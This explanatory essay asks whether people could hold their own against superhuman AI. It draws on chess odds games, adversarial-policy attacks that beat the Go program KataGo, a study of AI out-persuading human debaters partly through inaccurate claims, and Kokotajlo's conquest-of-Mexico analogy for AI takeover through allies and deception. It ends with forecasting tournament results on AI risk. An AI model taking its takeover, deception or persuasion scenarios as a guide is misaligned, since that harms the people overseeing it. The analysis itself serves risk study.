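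Yudkowsky's claim about brains could still be true. Two people's brains are built in much the same way, and both are very different from a mouse's, yet one person may play chess far better than the other after years of practice. A chess program has nothing like a brain's general ability to learn, and its programmers gave it the rules, which no mouse could grasp. The time programs took to cross the human range also depends on computer speed and on how much effort people put into each game. The data undermine the inference that AI will cross the range of human intelligence quickly because that range is small. A system that learned many subjects at once might cross it faster than a chess program crossed the human range in chess, but the record of games gives no reason to assume it would.

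Programs can take years to move through the range of human ability and still overtake the best players quickly. The best Go programs of 2011 could already beat most amateurs, but professionals remained well ahead until 2015, then lost their lead within about a year. Someone who waited for a program to beat a champion before thinking about superhuman Go would have had very little time to do so before it arrived.

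### Playing with pieces missing

Chess players have long used handicaps, called odds, to make games between unequal players interesting. The stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen. Odds games show how much extra material makes up for a lack of skill. This is relevant to AI because people would begin any conflict with it holding nearly all the world's money, weapons and power stations.

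Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity's chances against a superhuman AI with an amateur's chances against a grandmaster. titotal tested the comparison by playing against the chess engine Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. Without its queen, the engine lost nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, the results were about even over four games. When the engine was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one, and played about 30 more before winning one.

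titotal's method with an extra queen was to avoid risks and exchange pieces at every opportunity, since an extra queen matters more when little else is left on the board. An extra rook was much less useful because it starts in the corner and usually comes into play late, by which time Stockfish had won back most of the missing material. A weak player also gains less from a handicap than a strong one, who knows what to do with it. titotal concluded that some advantage in resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome, though nobody knows how large it would have to be against a superhuman AI.

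Stockfish was the wrong opponent for measuring that, however. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well, and against good replies an engine without a queen has no good moves. Developers connected with Leela Chess Zero have since trained versions of that engine for odds games. These versions choose moves that a human is likely to answer badly. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon, given an extra knight, beat the engine Komodo 5–1. In 2024, at the same odds, Leela beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman 15–3, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

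The strongest players also struggle in fast games. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best in the world at fast chess, lost to Leela 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the extra rook to help more and was surprised to lose. In another challenge, Leela gave up its queen for only a knight. Titled players competed for $300, with three minutes each and an extra second per move in the later games. Only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, 20–14, and even he had a losing score on his first day. Players needed more than 70 moves on average to win a game, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

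People do better with more time to think. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that the grandmaster Awonder Liang, playing Leela with an extra knight, scored only 2 points out of 10 at three minutes a game plus two seconds a move. Joel Benjamin, who also had an extra knight but played at the slow pace of traditional tournaments, was leading 4–3 with one game to go, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a forum thread in which Blass (2025) took part.

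In November 2025, 17 players in Jerusalem with an average rating of 2166 played 31 slow games against the chess engine Leela, which started each game without one of its rooks. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela scored 22 points out of 31, which by the Elo formula is a performance rating of 2321, about 155 above the players' average. In fast games at the same odds against some of the world's best players, its performance rating had been 2909. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a player rated 2400 would be an even match for Leela in slow games with an extra rook. By that estimate, a reasonably good club player rated 1600 would be 800 rating points short and could expect to score about 1% of the game points, even with the extra rook.

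An extra rook had long seemed more than enough for a master to beat any opponent. But strong players lost to Leela in complicated positions where they eventually overlooked something. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, whose author plays Leela occasionally, compares the experience to playing while tired. The blunders seem to be the player's own fault, and the wins do not feel very difficult. A person who loses this way could easily believe that a little more care would have won the game.

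The results therefore support titotal's claim that resources can make up for skill, but also show how easy it is to underestimate the amount needed. An estimate based on games against Stockfish was badly out of date once an engine could exploit human mistakes. Time also matters, and people might have little of it against an AI that acts quickly. titotal thinks people's advantage in resources could be enormous if they caught a hostile AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers. But a chess player knows that a game has started, while people would first have to detect that the AI was hostile, and a reader of the post objected that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence.

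### Beating KataGo

Three years after Lee called AI undefeatable, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained a second program by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program could also check what KataGo's neural network would do in any position. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million possibilities before each move, far more than KataGo needs to outplay any human.

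The attacking program plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help, and beat several superhuman programs with it.

Elo ratings can't describe this situation. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacking program, so a single scale would put the attacker far below KataGo and give it practically no chance of winning. Elo predicts results well only if players who do better against one opponent generally do better against others too.

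Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In one, KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but new attackers still beat it. One won 91% of games with an entirely different trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. Another used a bigger ring and won 56% of games against a later version, even when that version searched very deeply.

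For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues put the attacker and KataGo through nine rounds in which each trained against the other. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it at the same deep level of search. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence, won 81% at a shallower level. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, which also lost to the ring attack. Training against attacks helped somewhat, since attackers needed more computing power to beat the defended program when it searched deeply.

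KataGo's weakness is a reason to doubt that a superhuman system would be unbeatable. People might find a blind spot unrelated to its general ability. But to look for one, they would probably need a copy of the system that they could play against millions of times without its learning from the games, as Wang and colleagues had. AI companies could test their own models this way, but a system already at large and trying to avoid defeat would be much harder to study.

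The same weakness is less reassuring for anyone who has to rely on a superhuman system. KataGo's excellent results against strong players did not reveal that it would make a mistake most amateurs could avoid, and its developer could not remove the problem even after learning exactly what it was.

### Persuasion as a test away from the board

A Go program knows the rules, sees the whole board, and can play millions of practice games, learning at once whether it has won. An AI could not rehearse a conflict with humanity. Some things would also remain impossible to predict at any level of intelligence. AI Impacts has calculated that the path of a pinball is one example, after about a dozen bounces. On the other hand, the rules of Go prevent a program from lying, recruiting allies or attacking the other player's computer, any of which might help a clever opponent outside a game.

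Persuasion is a measurable skill that matters outside games. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, arranged nearly 19,000 written conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a human or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

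The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals, were paid £30 an hour to prepare, spent about eight hours on average doing so, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The other persuaders were professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, and the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with more than 1,000 entrants.

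| Persuaders | Average change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models changed people's ratings by about 13 points on average, roughly one and a half times as much as the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each debater and member of the public was, and none scored above the AI average. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching, during which the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead over them shrank to 4.1 points.

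The AI's persuasive advantage disappeared when the experimenters limited it to the debaters' message length and speed. Normally it replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under these limits. Across the groups, those who made more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong.

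In a further experiment, people had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, compared with the group that had talked about something else. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of these effects did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. There was no detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

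The participants were paid volunteers who exchanged written messages with strangers about matters in which they had little or nothing at stake. Persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied, and these rules may have made the humans slower than they would be outside the experiment. A friend or a door-to-door canvasser might do better than any of the people tested. Persuading someone to hand over a password or ignore a safety rule would also be harder than persuading them to give up a few pence.

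Even so, the AI beat specialists at a skill that people use on each other every day, so superhuman performance is not confined to games with fixed rules. Its advantage was much smaller than a chess engine's, and the apparent cause was easy to understand. But a company that deploys an AI has no reason to limit it to the speed of human typing, and one model can talk to millions of people at once. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only one conversation at a time on each subject, so their results don't show whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or build on each other.

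## The conquest of Mexico and other comparisons with unequal contests

Games and conversations test one skill at a time. A conflict with a superintelligent system would draw on many skills, and one side might lose everything. People with no experience of such a conflict look for comparisons in history or nature.

A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new one. A couple planning building work can ask 20 neighbours how long theirs took, and will probably get a better estimate than by studying their own plans. This works because the neighbours' houses are similar to theirs in the ways that affect building time, and because the couple ask all 20, not only those whose builders finished early.

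Superintelligence belongs to several classes of things. It would be a new technology, and humanity has survived every new technology so far. It would also be a newcomer more capable than the existing inhabitants, and such newcomers have often done the inhabitants great harm. Someone who thinks of it as a new technology will feel safer than someone who thinks of it as a more capable newcomer, even if both know the same things about AI.

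### Cortés in Mexico

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 Spaniards, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Two years later Cortés and his allies captured the city. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, offers the conquest as a precedent for an AI takeover.

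The Spaniards' steel, horses, crossbows and guns were all new to Mexico but did not make them invincible. According to HistoryNet, their guns took about a minute and a half to load, and Mexican obsidian blades were sharper than steel, though they broke easily. Many Spaniards came to prefer the local quilted cotton armour to their own.

Cortés was nearly defeated within months of landing. Easy victories on the coast, mostly over conscripts, had led him to underestimate Mexican soldiers. He then marched 300 Spaniards into Tlaxcala, an independent confederacy that had been fighting the Aztecs for almost 60 years. After several battles, 50 of the Spaniards were dead, most of the others were wounded, and food was running out. HistoryNet estimates that his porters could have carried only enough ammunition for 7 to 12 hours of hard fighting. The Tlaxcaltecs could have defeated him just by surrounding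 his camp.

After fighting Cortés, Tlaxcala's leaders made an alliance with him. The Aztecs had encircled Tlaxcala and were picking off its allies one by one. The leaders had seen Spanish guns and crossbows break up their own ranks, and realized that a few Spaniards could open gaps in an Aztec line for thousands of Tlaxcaltecs to pour through.

Cortés went on to Tenochtitlan, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him until the city rose up and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. For the final assault, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Kokotajlo himself gives these figures, which mean the Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army. Cortés also had 13 boats for fighting on the lake. He considered them so important that he commanded them himself, according to the American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico*.

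By then smallpox had struck, brought in 1520 by a second Spanish expedition, which the governor of Cuba had sent to replace Cortés. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) puts the deaths at 5 to 8 million. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* estimates that between a fifth and a third of the native population died. The Spaniards were largely immune, unlike their allies. The disease killed both the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac and Maxixcatl, the Tlaxcaltec leader whose faction had ended the war with Cortés.

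### Kokotajlo's inference

Kokotajlo argues that an AI takeover is less implausible than people think. Because an AI in a laboratory would start with little money and no army, people assume it would need almost magical technology to overcome the rest of the world. Cortés conquered Mexico with only modest advantages in weapons and cunning, although he too started with a tiny share of the available power, knew little about the country and had to fight other Spaniards along the way. Kokotajlo acknowledges that a few historical cases prove nothing about AI.

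He also cites Francisco Pizarro, who arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague, and captured the emperor at a meeting. Another example is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, and he did not benefit from a plague.

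In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a kind of diplomacy. The conqueror persuades people to obey, and each victory brings allies for the next. If every new alliance had doubled Cortés's original 500 men, eight alliances would have given him 128,000. One participant in the discussion said that, judging by equipment alone, he would have expected the Spaniards to beat a force perhaps ten times their size. Another replied that once an advantage is large enough to start this process, the final size of the conquest may depend more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage. The first participant's estimate left out the growth in allies, much as people misjudge an epidemic when they go by its first few cases.

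Some readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquest. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three history books. He points out that Cortés was already ruling through the captive emperor before smallpox arrived. That is a fair reply for the first year but a weaker one for the second, when Cortés had lost the capital and had to retake it from a population that smallpox had just ravaged.

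### Whose victory was it?

Historians have a more basic objection. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, says scholars spent centuries asking the misleading question of how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, first published in 2003, did much to change this. It argues that black and native fighters vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, an archaeologist's account of Tlaxcala's part in the war, considers the conquest impossible without such allies. HistoryNet goes further and calls the conquest a Tlaxcaltec victory for which the Spaniards took the credit.

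Historians still disagree about the role of weapons in the conquest. Restall thinks the steel sword mattered more than guns or horses, but Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* calls him less convincing on weapons than on native reactions to the invasion.

Kokotajlo tried to test his own account. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down what he expected to find, with probabilities, before reading a history of the conquests, and then graded his own answers. He had put 80% on concluding that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of succeeding without the epidemic, and he did conclude that. But his questions were vague, and the book he read was William Prescott's nineteenth-century history. Later historians have spent decades correcting Prescott's story of resourceful Europeans, and the ghost in Dyck's title is his.

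When a commenter recommended Restall and said that the Spaniards had not really conquered Mexico, Kokotajlo accepted most of the facts but still called it a conquest. He argued that the important factor for the comparison with AI is how much time people have to resist. If they can no longer get rid of the invaders after a certain date, they have lost by that date, even if the invaders take another century to control the whole country.

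This answers the complaint about the word "conquest", but Restall's correction also changes what the case is evidence for. Cortés's small force became the leading partner in a very large coalition rather than beating an empire on its own. It could do so because a council in Tlaxcala decided, for its own reasons and after an internal struggle, to let it live. Kokotajlo credits the conquistadors with unusual cunning, but at the decisive moment Cortés could do little but wait. The case shows that a takeover like this can happen, but this one depended on a decision that might easily have gone the other way.

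The Tlaxcaltecs' mistake is more instructive than Cortés's success. They had fought the Spaniards for days and had a good idea of what their weapons could do, but they were wrong about what would happen after their joint victory. As Carballo explains, powerful cities in Mexico took tribute from weaker ones but left their rulers and religion alone, and native allies expected the Spaniards to do much the same. Spain, however, wanted direct control. The Tlaxcaltecs had used the wrong reference class, judging the newcomers by the only empires they knew. Even so, they did better than most native peoples, keeping partial self-government for the rest of the century.

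A comparable story about AI would begin with people competing against each other, not with people fighting machines. A government or company might keep a system running despite doubts about it, because it was useful against a rival. Kokotajlo suggests a similar scenario in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge.

### The view from the shore

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly ask readers to imagine being an Aztec as the Spanish ships arrive. Someone who has never heard of guns can't include them in a list of dangers, however carefully he thinks. They argue that people could likewise lose to a superintelligent system by means they would not have thought possible. This is a version of the Vingean uncertainty that a club player faces against a chess engine.

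The scene is a fair warning against trusting such lists. But guns did not stay mysterious for long. The Tlaxcaltecs soon worked out that Spanish weapons were most dangerous at long range, and attacked at night, when the Spaniards could not see to use them. The weaker side sometimes has time to adapt to a surprise, and people facing a superintelligent system might or might not have that time.

The scene also starts with the Spanish ships already at the coast. *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Asterisk, says they spend very little space justifying their account of how superintelligence will arise. The takeover story in their later chapters relies on AI going rapidly from below human ability to far above it. If progress is slower, people will have time to learn from weaker systems first, like an Aztec who has had years to study smaller ships.

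### Gorillas

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a comparison that doesn't involve war, which he calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide to do with the forests, even though few people wish them harm. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their future in a world with machines much more intelligent than themselves.

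The conquest of Mexico can't show what a difference in intelligence would do, because Spaniards and Aztecs were equally intelligent. Humans and gorillas differ greatly in intelligence, which makes them a better comparison in this respect. The gorilla comparison also doesn't require the stronger side to want domination, so it is harder to dismiss with Steven Pinker's point that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. People have protected mountain gorillas well enough for their numbers to grow, which suggests that the weaker species can do well, but only if the stronger one wants it to.

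In other ways gorillas are a poor match, because they never influenced what humans became. The table lists the main differences.

| | Spaniards in Mexico | Humans and gorillas | A superintelligent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the stronger side | Came from overseas | Evolved | People design and train it |
| Chances to test it | A few battles | None | Many, though it might behave differently outside a test |
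| Rivalry within the stronger side | Spaniards fought one another | Humans fight one another | Several competing systems may exist |
| Early supplies | Native towns and porters | Independent of gorillas | People control its computers and electricity |
| Gap in individual intelligence | None | Large | Large, by definition |

People would have far more control at the start than gorillas ever had, as the last column shows, but Mexico is a reason not to rely too much on that advantage. The Tlaxcaltecs had tested Cortés and could have starved him, but they wanted his help more than they feared him. Rivalry among the Spaniards did not save anyone either, because when the governor of Cuba sent an army to arrest Cortés, Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his own.

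A bigger difference is that people design the system, whereas nobody in Mexico could choose what Cortés wanted. If developers can reliably give a system the goals they intend, both comparisons are much weaker, and if they can't, having built the system protects people much less.

### Did intelligence give humans their power?

The gorilla problem assumes that humans dominate other animals because each human is cleverer. Katja Grace disputes this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may spend much of her day fetching water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more, though he is no cleverer than Alice, because he can draw on the discoveries of all the people born between them and on institutions that let millions of strangers work together.

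If Grace is right, a system cleverer than any single person may be more like one brilliant person facing a whole civilization than like a human among gorillas. To gain power, it would need money, tools and people's cooperation, and people could refuse to provide them.

AI systems can also share and accumulate knowledge. A company can copy a trained model onto thousands of computers, whereas a human expert needs decades to train a successor. Developers also train models on a large part of what people have written, so a new system starts with much of the knowledge Bob inherited. Copies of one model might cooperate better than strangers do, though they might not all pursue the same goal.

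This reply weakens Grace's argument but doesn't refute it. Knowledge is easy to copy, but bank accounts, factories and trust are not, and people would still decide who received them. The conquest of Mexico supports Grace's view of what power consists of, because the Spaniards' advantages came from inherited technology and allied armies, not from better brains. But it gives less reason to hope that people would refuse to share power, since the Tlaxcaltecs gave Cortés an army in the belief that they would benefit.

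### Russian roulette or surgery

A comparison can also change what people assume will happen if nobody acts. Opponents of building superintelligence often compare it to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, a player has about a 17% chance of dying, and can avoid the danger completely by putting the gun down.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. Everyone now alive will eventually die, and a superintelligent system might find cures for disease and ageing. Suppose a patient has one year to live but could expect 20 more after a successful operation. A 17% risk of dying in surgery, about the same as in one round of Russian roulette, would be well worth taking, because an 83% chance of 20 years averages more than 16 years, compared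 with one year without surgery.

The two pictures differ in substance about what people lose by refusing. Bostrom's answer fits best if only people who already exist count. Individuals are mortal, but humanity has no fatal illness, and if future generations count, their lives are at stake too. A patient also decides for himself, while a company that built superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, many of them young and healthy. And surgeons know how many earlier patients survived, while no such record exists for superintelligence.

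Surgery can also be delayed, and Bostrom's paper is mainly about when to go ahead. Suppose about 1% of people die each year, and building the system now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, so a person alive today has an 80% chance of surviving. If a year of safety work would cut the risk to 18%, waiting gives that person a 0.99 × 0.82 chance, or about 81%. On these numbers, even someone who accepts the surgery comparison should prefer to wait a year. Waiting another year would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk by enough to offset the 1% chance of dying during that year.

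### From a comparison to a probability

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that something can never happen. Cortés's conquest of Mexico shows that a few newcomers with hardly any resources can end up ruling millions of people. Humans have endangered gorillas without being hostile to them, so a more intelligent species can be dangerous without hostility.

Estimating a probability from such cases requires knowing how often similar attempts failed. When someone asked Kokotajlo about this after his talk, he guessed that between six and twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas and died of starvation or something similar. Three successes and twelve failures would give a success rate of 20%. Leaving out the expeditions that never found an empire would raise the rate to nearly 100%, while adding every failed invasion in history would lower it far below 20%. The couple with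 the building work could decide which cases to count by checking which houses were like theirs. To do the same for superintelligence, people would first need to know which features of a conquest decide its outcome, and whether an AI system would share them.

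## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: forecasts checked against events

Forecasters routinely choose reference classes, and some do it much better than others. Tetlock, who had found political experts to be poor forecasters, later ran tournaments on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. The people with the best records became known as superforecasters. They have had plenty of practice with clear feedback, so if trained judgement can do better than intuition about superhuman AI, they are obvious people to ask.

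The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers work with Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. About 30 of the experts answered as AI specialists.

### Four months of forecasting and argument

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director, who explains how the tournament worked. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that each contained both groups. Finally, every team read the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to revise. Participants also had to explain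 their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words.

Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. For questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030, the institute set aside money for bonuses based on a proper scoring rule, which rewards people for stating what they really believe. A common example is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a penalty, so lower is better. Someone who believes that the chance is q should expect a penalty of

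q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when f equals q. Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected penalty larger.

A bonus for accuracy that wasn't payable until 2100 would not motivate participants, so on the long-range questions they also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and could earn money by predicting well. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, this method worked about as well as paying people for accuracy, and both worked better than paying for neither. But that experiment used questions that were answered quickly, so it doesn't show that superforecasters are worth imitating on questions about the end of the century.

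### What the two groups predicted

The researcher Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the final median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe means AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
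| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median probability for human extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups differ much less on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to end in extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, though this is only a rough guide. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all.

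The groups disagreed much more about what AI would do to the world than about how capable it would become. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, which the institute defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster in 2060. The experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters 2% to 3%. The groups still disagreed about extinction when a survey after the tournament had them assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. Under that assumption, the superforecasters who answered put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225%, and the experts put it at 6%, up from 2%.

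People with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems. People with high estimates replied that companies would give AI control of those systems because it was efficient, and that a hostile AI might need to succeed only once. They named engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and technologies not yet invented as possible means.

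### Why so few people changed their minds

During the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction this century fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he would not put much weight even on this movement. The participants had been influencing one another, and outside news may have affected them too. Many had also dropped out. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts the rate at 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. If the most worried experts left first, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

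Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side persuaded the other much. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where no result could prove them wrong for decades. As evidence, they report that the participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

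The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of this. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2045 can honestly make an ordinary forecast for 2024 and an alarming one for 2100. Misjudging the other participants after months of reading their arguments is harder to excuse.

The format may have been partly to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled waiting more than a week for replies and being on teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, saw some excellent ones and others that reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In some exchanges, an expert based a forecast on Toby Ord's book about existential risk, and a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion.

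### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results for four questions about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

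| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single surprise can't show that a forecast of 2.3% was wrong, because events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. Forecasters are well calibrated if, over many forecasts, the things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. If the four questions had been independent, the chance of all four results would have been about one in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and one in 500 based on the experts'. But the questions were not independent. The same advances in language models improved several of the scores, so a forecaster who made one mistake about language models could have got every question wrong.

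The experts' lead was also smaller than it looks. On the Olympiad question, their forecast of 8.6% gets a Brier penalty of 0.84, compared with 0.95 for a forecast of 2.3% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters did, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

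Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the middle of a class and someone near the bottom. Trained judgement therefore beat untrained judgement, at least on questions that were settled within three years.

But individual superforecasters and experts could not beat two simple rules, which were to predict that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. However, the no-change rule would have wrongly predicted no pandemic in 2020. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule slightly, but not the trend rule.

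The institute had hoped to learn whose views about extinction deserved more trust. It compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

### Too slow and too fast

The institute has since set up a standing panel to forecast AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median estimate of an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means AI that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In 2022, under a different definition, the superforecasters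 had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

Other forecasters have expected AI to advance faster than it did. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. When they later compared it with events, they found that progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. Many older predictions of when human-level AI would arrive have also proved too early. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 such predictions. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions resembled those of amateurs and older predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast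 was that human-level AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

Moving every forecast in one direction can't correct these errors. They also concern different things, since the tournament's forecasters underestimated scores on particular tests, while the failed predictions were about machines that could do everything a person can. AI might keep scoring higher on tests than forecasters expect and still take longer to change the world than its enthusiasts expect.

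### From three years to a century

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a couple of years. Before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that forecasting contests were a poor fit for existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and early signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

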